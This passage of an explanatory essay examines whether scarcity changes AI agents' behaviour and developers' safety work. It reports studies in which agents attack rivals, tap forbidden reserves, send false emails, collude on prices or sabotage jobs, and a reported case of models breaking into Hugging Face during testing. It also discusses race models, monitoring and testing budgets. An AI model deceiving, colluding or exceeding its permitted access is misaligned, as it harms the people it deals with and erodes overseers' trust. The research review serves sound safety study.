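The researchers also tested a remedy that helps to separate the effect of the wording from that of the task's difficulty. An extra model call removes the urgent language and accumulated error logs from the record before the planning model sees it, but leaves the task just as hard. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop in rule-following shrank from 22.4 points to 12.5, so a good part of the drop came from the text it was reading. For GPT-4o, the drop shrank only from 16.6 points to 14.6. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting made no useful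 difference, with a drop of 18.0 points.

The single category also covers two different failures. According to Jiang and Tang, Qwen3-8B mostly lost track of the rules in long conversations, whereas GPT-4o kept track of them but wrote arguments for setting them aside. The first is a failure of reasoning, and the second looks more like a failure of alignment.

### Two survival games

Experiments in simulated worlds can take resources away from a model instead of only telling it that they are short. In two studies from 2025, agents could run out of what they needed to remain in the simulation, and both studies found behaviour that fits the unfavourable argument.

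Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents in a version of Sugarscape, a computer model in which agents gather food on a grid. The agents often shared energy when resources were plentiful, but under extreme scarcity some of the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80% of cases. In DECIDE-SIM, a simulation by Alireza Mohamadi and Ali Yavari, agents that need power can draw on a shared supply, help each other or tap a forbidden reserve that humans depend on. Many of the eleven models tapped the reserve more often when power was short, though some never did.

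In both games, the agent can solve its problem at once by doing something harmful. The games show that some models will do so, but a shortage of heaters doesn't normally come with such a shortcut. A world that includes ordinary business gives a better idea of how often scarcity leads to harm when nobody has set up a harmful option in advance.

### Low stock and false emails

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a setting much closer to the heater shop. They used Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs in which several agents, usually four, each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and its business closes if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. The agents buy stock, set prices, trade with each other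 and write emails, and each is scored on its own profit. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

The study covers 20 such years, 13 models and 2,583 emails between agents. An email counts as misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices or otherwise collude against customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails, and an ordinary program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. In one case of collusion, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro and suggested they both charge $3.00 for water.

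By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. The misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years and in 59 of the 79 businesses. About 65% of them were false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. Repeating the whole classification with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. All three rates may be too low. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand, and the first judge flagged only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned.

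Li and colleagues then looked for conditions that made a misaligned email more likely. An agent with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. So if 12% of an agent's emails were misaligned when its shelves were full, a ratio of 1.58 would mean about 18% were misaligned when its shelves were nearly empty.

This is the only result in the study that ties misconduct to scarcity, and it is fragile. A ratio of 1 would mean no link, and the plausible range runs from 1.09 to 2.29. With the labels from the two other judges, the ratio falls to 1.36 and 1.31, and both ranges include 1. It is 1.10 when only the emails that all three judges considered misaligned are counted. But the link remains when the labels are decided by a majority vote of the judges. It also remains when each agent is compared with itself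 at different times (1.51), so it exists not only because agents that manage stock poorly also lie more.

Even the comparison within agents can't establish a cause, because nobody took stock away from agents at random. A confused agent might forget both to reorder and what it had already paid for.

### A lie or a slip

Suppose the shop's assistant is nearly out of heaters and falsely tells a rival, "I paid you yesterday for ten." It may be lying to get the heaters, or it may have lost track of its payments while dealing with the shortage. Li and colleagues can't tell which of these explains their result, so it's unclear whether the result is about alignment or reasoning quality.

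Some of their evidence points to carelessness. They had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the false claims, and the first judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of the summaries. Agents also seldom checked their facts. They sent 755 emails containing a claim that one of their tools could have settled, but they had checked such a claim right before sending only about a fifth of those emails.

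But carelessness doesn't fully explain the false claims. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a ledger that the agent could read, and in 73% of these cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. An agent that misstates an account it has just read is either very confused or not trying to be accurate. The summaries may also leave out intentions. For 69 emails that looked innocent, the agent's reasoning showed that it knew it was misleading the recipient.

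Agents also kept their promises to hand over money or goods more often in misaligned emails (57%) than in neutral ones (32%). A model that was confused about everything would probably do the reverse.

"Low stock" means the lowest quarter of stock levels in each simulated year, so some emails always count as coming from agents in scarcity, even if every agent is comfortable. An agent with $5,000 in the bank and a delivery due tomorrow could qualify. Falling revenue, a more direct sign of the shop's money troubles, had no detectable link with misaligned emails. But only 196 emails were usable for that test, and the plausible range for the ratio, 0.28 to 2.45, is consistent with a strong effect in either direction.

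Misaligned replies were more firmly linked to other agents' conduct than to scarcity. If one of the last five emails from a rival was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times higher, and this result held up under every check. The odds also fell by about 10% with each simulated month, although Li and colleagues had expected them to rise towards the end of the year. Someone familiar with the survival bandit might have expected the same, because its poor agents gamble when few rounds remain.

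### A world where thinking uses up energy

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) combines a compute limit with a scarce environment. Five agents earn energy by answering exam questions and lose it with every token they write. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops, and it can start again only if another agent gives it energy. This matches the case in which the shop's assistant pays for its own reasoning out of the £900, so *c* depends on *r*.

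Each call to a model costs

C = k × T × S^α

T is the number of tokens the agent writes, including its reasoning, and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. The constant k is 0.015, and α sets how much more energy a larger model uses per token. In the normal run α is 0.5, so energy use per token rises with the square root of model size. Writing a thousand tokens then uses 30 units of energy for a 4-billion-parameter model (0.015 × 1,000 × 2) and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model.

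A simulation lasts up to 30 days. Every morning there are twelve jobs, four each of easy, medium and hard questions, worth 200, 500 and 800 units. The agents first recommend actions to each other, which uses tokens. Then each agent chooses to attempt a job, give energy away or do nothing, which uses 10 units. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents who solve the same job split the reward. The instructions state how many units a token uses and the rule about stopping, and agents can see what happened to them over the last ten days.

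Hansen and colleagues ran each experiment in a competitive version, where each agent's goal is to maximise its own energy, and a cooperative version, where the goal is to maximise the whole group's energy. They then changed one thing at a time. The two changes most relevant here are reducing the resources that thinking uses and halving the number of jobs.

The table shows the average number of days each model stayed active in the competitive version and roughly how many tokens it wrote per day, calculated by dividing its daily energy use by the energy required per token.

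| Model (billions of parameters) | Normal run | Cheaper thinking | Half the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30 days, 4,200 tokens | 30 days, 4,400 tokens | 30 days, 3,900 tokens |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30 days, 3,500 tokens | 30 days, 3,700 tokens | 30 days, 3,700 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30 days, 4,700 tokens | 30 days, 4,700 tokens | 30 days, 3,700 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14 days, 7,800 tokens | 30 days, 7,600 tokens | 9 days, 7,700 tokens |
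| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5 days, 10,000 tokens | 30 days, 10,200 tokens | 7 days, 9,000 tokens |

### When thinking gets cheaper

In the "no size penalty" run, Hansen and colleagues reduced the energy used for thinking by setting α to zero, so that every model used energy at the same rate. They wanted to know whether the larger models ran out of energy because of the penalty or because they write so much. No agent stopped in either version of this run.

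Setting α to zero removes the penalty, but it also lowers the energy charge for a thousand tokens to 15 units for every model, half the previous rate for the 4-billion-parameter models and a third of the rate for the largest model. This left the whole society better off, so equal treatment does not explain why the two larger models survived. At the flat rate of 15, they earned 1.74 and 1.51 units for every unit they used. At a flat rate of 30, the normal rate for the small models, the same behaviour would have earned them about 0.87 and 0.76, and both would have kept losing energy.

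The token counts are more interesting for the argument about scarcity, because no model changed its daily output by more than about 6% when the price fell by a half to two thirds. The agents wrote about as much when thinking was two or three times as expensive and their survival depended on it. The share of hard jobs among those they attempted was 38% at either price.

This world meets almost every condition the favourable argument requires. The limit is real, and the agents know about it. They can remember what past choices led to, and waste brings them closer to stopping. An agent of the kind that Lieder and Griffiths describe would think less as thinking used more of its resources, but these agents didn't. They may have been unable to, because a small model's habits of reasoning come from its training. In the experiments with token budgets, too, training made models brief far more successfully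 than a limit imposed afterwards.

Another change to the rules supports this reading. When Hansen and colleagues removed the morning discussion, the competitive agents used less energy, and the 8-billion-parameter model lasted 27 days on average, up from 14. Agents chose the same job as each other more often, 21 times per run compared with 13 before, but on balance the larger models were still better off without the discussion. They could have saved energy under the original rules by keeping their recommendations very short, but they didn't.

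### When jobs get scarcer

Cutting the number of jobs from twelve to six makes the world poorer without changing the price of thinking. In the competitive version, all three small models stayed active for all 30 days in every run and still earned more than they spent, although Hansen and colleagues had expected the agents to struggle with six jobs. The two larger models stopped in every run, as they had with twelve jobs.

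The five agents also used less energy, by an average of 16.5 units a day in the competitive version and 18.5 in the cooperative one. Much of the saving came from the step where they decide what to do, but it was uneven, and Nemotron used slightly more than before. The overall drop fits the favourable argument, which predicts that agents will dither less when there is less to go round. Hansen and colleagues tentatively prefer another explanation, that a list of only six jobs gave the agents fewer options to write about. If so, they saved energy because the decision was easier, and would have saved just as much if the six remaining jobs had offered twice the reward.

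The shortage probably wasn't a binding limit. Five agents could do at most five jobs a day, and six were available. Once the two larger models had stopped, three agents had six jobs to choose from. The shortage did reduce the agents' choice, especially of well-paid hard jobs, which fell from four a day to two. As a result, they chose the same job more often, 17 times per run compared with 13. Offering only three jobs a day would have been a much harsher test.

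Scarcity helped most in the cooperative version, where Nemotron and Qwen3.5-4B attempted more hard jobs when there were fewer jobs overall, and got more of them right. Nemotron's earnings per unit spent rose from 0.91 to 1.27, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.86 to 1.28. A shorter list may have helped them spot the jobs worth doing. Gemma did worse, stopping in three of the five runs, compared with two when there were twelve jobs. So the claim that small models survive scarcity holds without exception only when the agents compete.

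### Gifts, advice and sabotage

No agent gave anything away in the normal competitive run. In the cooperative run, 29% of Gemma's actions were gifts, almost all gifts went to the two larger models, and some donors stopped running as a result. When thinking used few resources and no agent stopped running, none gave anything in either version. Scarcity created the need for help, but agents responded to it only because they shared a goal.

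Reviving the larger models was probably a mistake, because they gained less than half as much energy as they used. The gifts mostly moved energy from agents that used it well to agents that used it badly. The donors were apparently trying to follow their instructions but reasoned poorly about how to do so. Measuring only the group's energy or only the gifts would therefore give an incomplete picture of their behavior.

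Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that it paid nothing to anyone who solved it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only when competing.

That is only partly reassuring. Sabotage uses up the day's action, so the agent gives up a job it could have done instead. An agent that wants as much energy as possible for itself gains nothing when a rival goes without, and there were enough jobs for everyone. In the Sugarscape-style game, by contrast, an attack could win the attacker food. The sabotage experiment also can't show whether scarcity makes sabotage more likely, because the option was available only in a world with the usual twelve jobs, never with six.

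Agents were selfish in milder ways when they lost nothing by it. Competing agents more often recommended that several rivals take the same job, which would split the reward, and some asked rivals for donations. This is closer to what the shop's assistant might do, since it has little reason to wreck the wholesaler's stock but might well advise the two bigger shops to wait until next week.

All of these results come from five runs per setting, with models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Many of the measurements vary widely from run to run, and Hansen and colleagues warn that rewording the instructions could change what the agents do. A stronger model might ration its tokens better when they are expensive, but it might also notice sooner when sabotage would benefit it.

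## Cost pressure on developers: models and the record

A developer can be short of money, time or staff while its model has all the computation it could use. Apart from the claim that poor laboratories innovate more, most arguments about developer budget pressure are about its harms. In these arguments, a company under pressure first trims its safety work, and its models then behave worse. There is much better evidence for the first step than for the second.

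### A race where caution slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *a* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *a* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

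A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

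s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A higher μ makes ability matter more than risk-taking, so teams gain less by cutting corners.

Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a close race is a dangerous one. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

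| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five bitter rivals, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams with half the enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two bitter rivals, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

This model does not include money. Teams take fewer precautions because precautions could lose them the race, and they would do the same with unlimited funds. If money buys ability, it can increase or reduce caution. When abilities are public, a grant to the leading team widens its lead and makes it more careful, while a grant to the runner-up makes the leader less careful.

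Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race of this kind. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the largest possible risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

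In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high just after the rival had made one. Players also tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players were volunteers who risked only their own winnings, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect is in companies.

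### The safety budget

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that has to give up some usefulness to make a system safer. The developer's *safety budget* is how much usefulness, money or time it will give up for safety. Someone who wants safer AI can therefore work on methods that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or try to increase the budget.

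For example, suppose the company that makes the shop's assistant is willing to delay its release by five days for the sake of safety. It has three measures to choose from:

| Measure | Days needed | Bad orders prevented, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with lying suppliers | 2 | 40 |
| Tests with nearly bankrupt shops | 3 | 30 |
| Outside audit | 10 | 50 |

In five days the company can run both sets of tests and prevent 70 bad orders. If automation cuts the audit to three days, the company can complete the supplier tests and the audit in the same five days and prevent 90. If the company instead waits 15 days, it can use all three measures at their old speeds and prevent 120.

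This reasoning only works if the developer picks the measures that give the most safety per unit of cost. Redwood Research describes two situations where that may be true. In one, a "rushed reasonable developer" agrees completely with the person who wants safety but has to hurry, for example because a competitor it thinks would be disastrous as a leader is only a year behind. This developer chooses the best measures without prompting.

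Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks, but other people can put some pressure on it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the developer might then accept changes up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones that improve safety most at that cost.

Redwood Research also argues that making a reasonable developer more powerful in any way, which would include making it richer, leads it to spend more on safety. The argument assumes diminishing returns: a company that is already advancing quickly gains less from going slightly faster, so it is more willing to give up some speed. In practice the effect is weaker because advances leak to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer with limited political will, because its concessions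 depend on how much pressure its employees can apply, and more money doesn't increase that pressure.

According to its author, the whole model fails when the pressure comes from people who disagree with the company about what is safe. The company then does whatever satisfies those people. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers have to name the measures in advance and choose ones that somebody can verify. If the public is angry about rude replies, the company behind the shop's assistant may spend all five days on politeness and prevent no bad orders. Redwood Research thinks such cases may well matter more than the ones the model fits.

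A legal limit on risk would make companies choose efficiently again, since they would look for the cheapest way to stay under it. The author doubts this will happen. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than negotiate over them. He suggests making companies care more about risk in general and then steering that concern towards useful measures, or campaigning for specific actions that companies can feasibly be made to take. A company's total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to how much safer its models are.

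### Cheaper computing power can help or hurt

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) contains an older, formal counterpart to Redwood Research's claim about richer developers. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone.

The result depends on three numbers. Safety improves with computing power at a rate α, performance improves at a rate β, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies its computing power for both purposes by *k*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

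k^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in prices lets the developer buy four times as much computing power for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41%. If θ is 2, they halve, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

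Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. A small one can make things worse by making the race closer. Even subsidising a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals often does harm, and the difference has to be large before the subsidy reliably helps. The researchers chose values of θ to illustrate the possibilities and didn't estimate it for real systems, so their results don't establish whether today's companies would be safer with more money, but they do show that we can't assume richer developers are safer.

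### The record on testing time

The best-known report of a company cutting its safety work is a 2025 Financial Times story that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the story and quotes someone who was a tester at the time: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models. The reply is somewhat convincing, because a program may do in a day what took a team a week. It would be more convincing with figures for what the automated tests covered.

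The companies later reported periods of access longer than "days". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked them to state the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had received before a release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later edition of the same survey, both answers to this question were "more than two weeks".

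These figures give the longest access, so other testers may have had much less. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they ran out of queries before finishing a thorough test. The companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute partly confirm this. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that outside testers had higher limits than ordinary customers but still faced caps.

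Tests have also become more expensive. Axios reported that the larger tests now needed to measure hacking ability use so much computing power that some are too costly to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, gave an example in which the tester, rather than the developer, is short of money. He said a client wanted a harder version of a popular test, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

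Staff can also be scarce. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, an independent evaluator, had not directly tested GPT-5.5 because METR lacked the capacity and gave priority to a longer pilot with OpenAI on the risks of automated AI research and loss of control.

A good deal of evidence supports the other side. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5.5, it named several outside testers, including British and American government institutes, and described their findings in a published safety report. METR published its own report on GPT-5 and said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have final control over what their own reports include about outside tests.

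Some safeguards also now need much less computation. The 2025 version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to serve a model. The next version added only about one per cent. Redwood Research calls this kind of improvement safety technology. A company that adopted it could spend less on safety without increasing the risk to anyone.

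Outside testing has grown since the summer of 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, described principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

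### A promise of computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to work on aligning superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team responsible had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

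Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered a fixed stock. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in a model of the near future, a fifth of the original stock is only 1.25% of the total two years later. The team seems to have had trouble getting what it needed, but the episode doesn't show why. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars at the time, so it could have been short of chips, in a hurry to use them for new products, or less interested in the research than before.

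### Money, haste and priority

A company may trim its safety work because it is short of money, because it is racing a rival, or because it doesn't care much about the work. One way to tell whether money is the problem is to ask what would happen if somebody gave the company a large sum with no conditions. The company would run longer safety tests if money were the problem, and otherwise would leave them as they are.

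By this test, lack of cash explains little about the leading companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the documents for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. One of Canal's software flaws, at the top price, would cost less than a millionth of that $131 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its cash isn't all spare, but it could pay for a great many tests.

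Computing power is scarcer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that demand for it has historically exceeded the available capacity. Safety research, capability research and customers all compete for the same chips. Yet the filing also shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users, and included some safety work. Anthropic chose how to divide that computing power, so a shortage of it for safety research partly reflects the company's priorities.

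The evidence for haste is stronger. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz similarly interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behave the same way, and more money wouldn't change that.

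*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of devoting more computing power to safety and of slowing the race. In the model, three companies race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates the engineering of AI and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company raises that share to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If they all follow a common rule on how much they spend on capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

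These percentages aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan's model also favours delay, because it assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. But the comparison shows how, when haste causes the risk, a fivefold increase in the safety share can leave most of it in place.

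The remedies differ accordingly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a legal minimum number of days of testing before a company may use a new model internally, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Every company would have to wait, so none would lose ground by testing properly. The auditors that Stan describes might find more faults, but audits don't remove the reward for speed. Gan makes this criticism of the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which requires controls and audits but sets no pace limit or penalties.

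Low priority is harder to detect from outside, because a company that cares little about safety may publish the same short test as one that feels rushed. xAI may be an example of low priority. It reported the longest outside access in the 2025 survey, but the reviewers for the 2026 index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and gave it a failing grade. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the reviewers may have missed some of its work. Weeks of outside access do little for safety if nobody at the company acts on the results. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, but that legal duty doesn't determine the size of its safety budget.

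### From a shorter test to a worse model

None of this evidence measures how a model's behaviour changes when its developer is under pressure. A test can reveal a fault in a model but doesn't change the model, so it helps only if the company then fixes the fault or holds the model back. If a longer test had shown the makers of the shop's assistant that it trusts lying suppliers, and they had released it anyway, the shop would be no better off.

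Press reports are good evidence that testers felt rushed, particularly when several testers say so independently. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, since a tester with plenty of time has less reason to call a journalist. Axios also printed no reply from the companies about testing time. Company statements can establish facts only the company knows, such as who had access to a model and for how long. But companies choose which facts to publish, and a figure like "more than two weeks" doesn't show what the testers were able to do in that time.

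Comparing GPT-4 with o3 doesn't help much in measuring the effect of shorter testing, because the two models differ in nearly every other way too. A company could measure it by recording the day on which testers found each serious fault. A cut from six weeks to two would do little harm if nearly all the faults turned up in the first week, but if testers were still finding new ones in the sixth, a model released after two weeks would have had faults that longer testing would have caught.

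Alongside the squeeze on testers, Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative during safety testing. A shortened test before release can't have caused this serious misconduct, because it happened during a test. Reporting the two together makes it easy to assume a link. The incident fits better with the argument of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. On that view, when a test happens matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside testers had finished their work on GPT-5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

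### How a company's costs reach the model

Costs affect a model more directly once customers are using it. Suppose the company that makes the shop's assistant charges £30 a month. The shop places 500 orders a month, the assistant writes 4,000 tokens for each, and a second model uses 1,000 tokens to check each order for fraud. That makes 2.5 million tokens, which cost the company £25 at £10 per million. If the price of computing power doubles, the cost rises to £50, and the company loses £20 a month on the shop.

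The company could cap the assistant at 2,000 tokens per order, which would cut the cost to £30. The cap would limit the assistant's compute, which usually worsens answers to hard problems, and the company wouldn't have to announce it.

Or it could keep the 4,000 tokens and switch to a smaller model that costs half as much per token, which also brings the cost to £30. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Both methods replace the assistant with a different one instead of limiting how long it may think, so any safety tests on the original no longer strictly apply. Even small changes after testing raise this problem. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release.

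The company could also save money on the fraud check by using a weaker model, checking only some of the orders or giving the checker fewer tokens. Leong (2026) found in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a safety check given too few tokens may return no verdict. Dropping the check altogether would save the company only £10, and it would still lose money. But the check is tempting to cut because the owner would soon notice a slower or less capable assistant, and might not notice a missing fraud check until a supplier took the money.

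Companies sometimes pay for a more expensive check. OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents with one of its most capable reasoning models, set to maximum effort, which reads the agents' entire conversations and their reasoning. This protects OpenAI's own systems, where it would bear much of the loss. The shop's owner would bear the loss from a fraudulent order, so the assistant's maker has less reason to pay for a thorough check.

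A company that devotes more computing power to safety can also tighten its customers' limits. Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power starts with 45% for customers and 5% for safety. In one version, a regulator requires extra safety research, and the computing power for it comes from the customers' share. Safety's share rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. The customers' share falls to 35.2%, a loss of more than a fifth. If the maker of the shop's assistant passed that loss on as a lower token cap, the assistant would have fewer tokens for checking suppliers.

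## How arguments go wrong when they mix the three

When computing power becomes more expensive, the maker of the shop's assistant can respond by lowering the token cap. An argument that links the company's costs to the assistant's mistakes therefore moves from one kind of scarcity to another, but it can still be sound because each step has a mechanism. Other arguments connect the kinds of scarcity only by using the same word for them. Someone takes evidence about tokens, poor people or companies without enough chips, calls it "scarcity", and draws a conclusion about a different kind.

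### From few tokens to little energy

Written out, the argument in the popular post by stone vell, which has no data, is:

1. A language model with few tokens gives more focused answers.
2. So scarcity improves an agent's decisions.
3. An autonomous system with little energy faces scarcity.
4. So it makes more strategic choices.

In line 1, the agent has a limited capacity to think (*c*), and in line 3 it is short of something in its environment (*r*). Line 2 connects the two only because it doesn't specify what the agent is short of.

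The mechanisms that stone vell offers fit only the first case, in which an agent has few tokens. According to the post, such an agent prunes irrelevant options, works at a more abstract level and stores information more compactly. These are all ways to think with fewer tokens, but a delivery robot with a nearly flat battery can still use as many tokens as before. It also has some reason to use more, since a wrong turning that used to waste a minute could now leave it stranded. Similarly, if a lying supplier takes £900 from the shop, an owner with £90,000 loses one per cent of the cash and an owner with £900 loses all of it. Checking suppliers is worth far more to the poor owner, so a shortage of cash is a reason to raise the token cap.

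The conclusion is safer if thinking and acting draw on the same supply, as when the robot's processor drains the battery that turns its wheels. A shortage then gives the agent a reason to think less, but the agent may not act on it. The agents in *The Energy Society* wrote about as much when thinking used a lot of energy as when it used little.

Jiang and Tang, who do have data, put deadlines, step limits, money and computation in one category, and they have a better reason than a shared word. They define resource scarcity as a situation in which following the rules would take more than the agent has. An agent with too few steps left to finish the required checks has to fail or break a rule, and so does an agent that can't afford the authorised option.

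Their evidence isn't always about a shortage, however. In a preliminary study, agents planned trips in runs of more than fifty steps, compared with ten to twenty in standard tests. They met fewer of the requirements, particularly those the user had stated, such as a budget. A tight step limit can't explain this, because the agents had more steps than usual. They may have lost track of the requirements during such a long run.

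A shortage can also stop an agent from breaking a rule. In Jiang and Tang's travel example, company policy forbids flying, and an agent with no money couldn't buy a plane ticket anyway. This leaves a narrower claim, that a shortage tempts an agent to break a rule if it blocks the permitted option and leaves a forbidden one open. The shop's token cap may well do both, since five hundred tokens could be too few to confirm that a supplier has the heaters but are plenty for writing "stock confirmed".

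### From people to machines

stone vell also appeals to the 20-watt human brain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, uses the same 20 watts for a more modest point. The brain proves that human-level intelligence can run on very little power, so AI has plenty of room to become more efficient. That seems right. It doesn't follow that the low wattage made the brain intelligent, and a snail gets by on much less.

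There is better evidence about people in psychology. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that a shortage of one thing uses up "bandwidth", their word for the mind's capacity. Princeton Alumni Weekly gives their example of a dieter who can't stop thinking about food, and quotes their claim that scarcity "makes us dumber". Someone who wants to apply this to AI might argue:

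1. People who are short of something concentrate on it and neglect other things.
2. An AI agent can be short of things too.
3. So a shortage will make the agent concentrate, and neglect other things.

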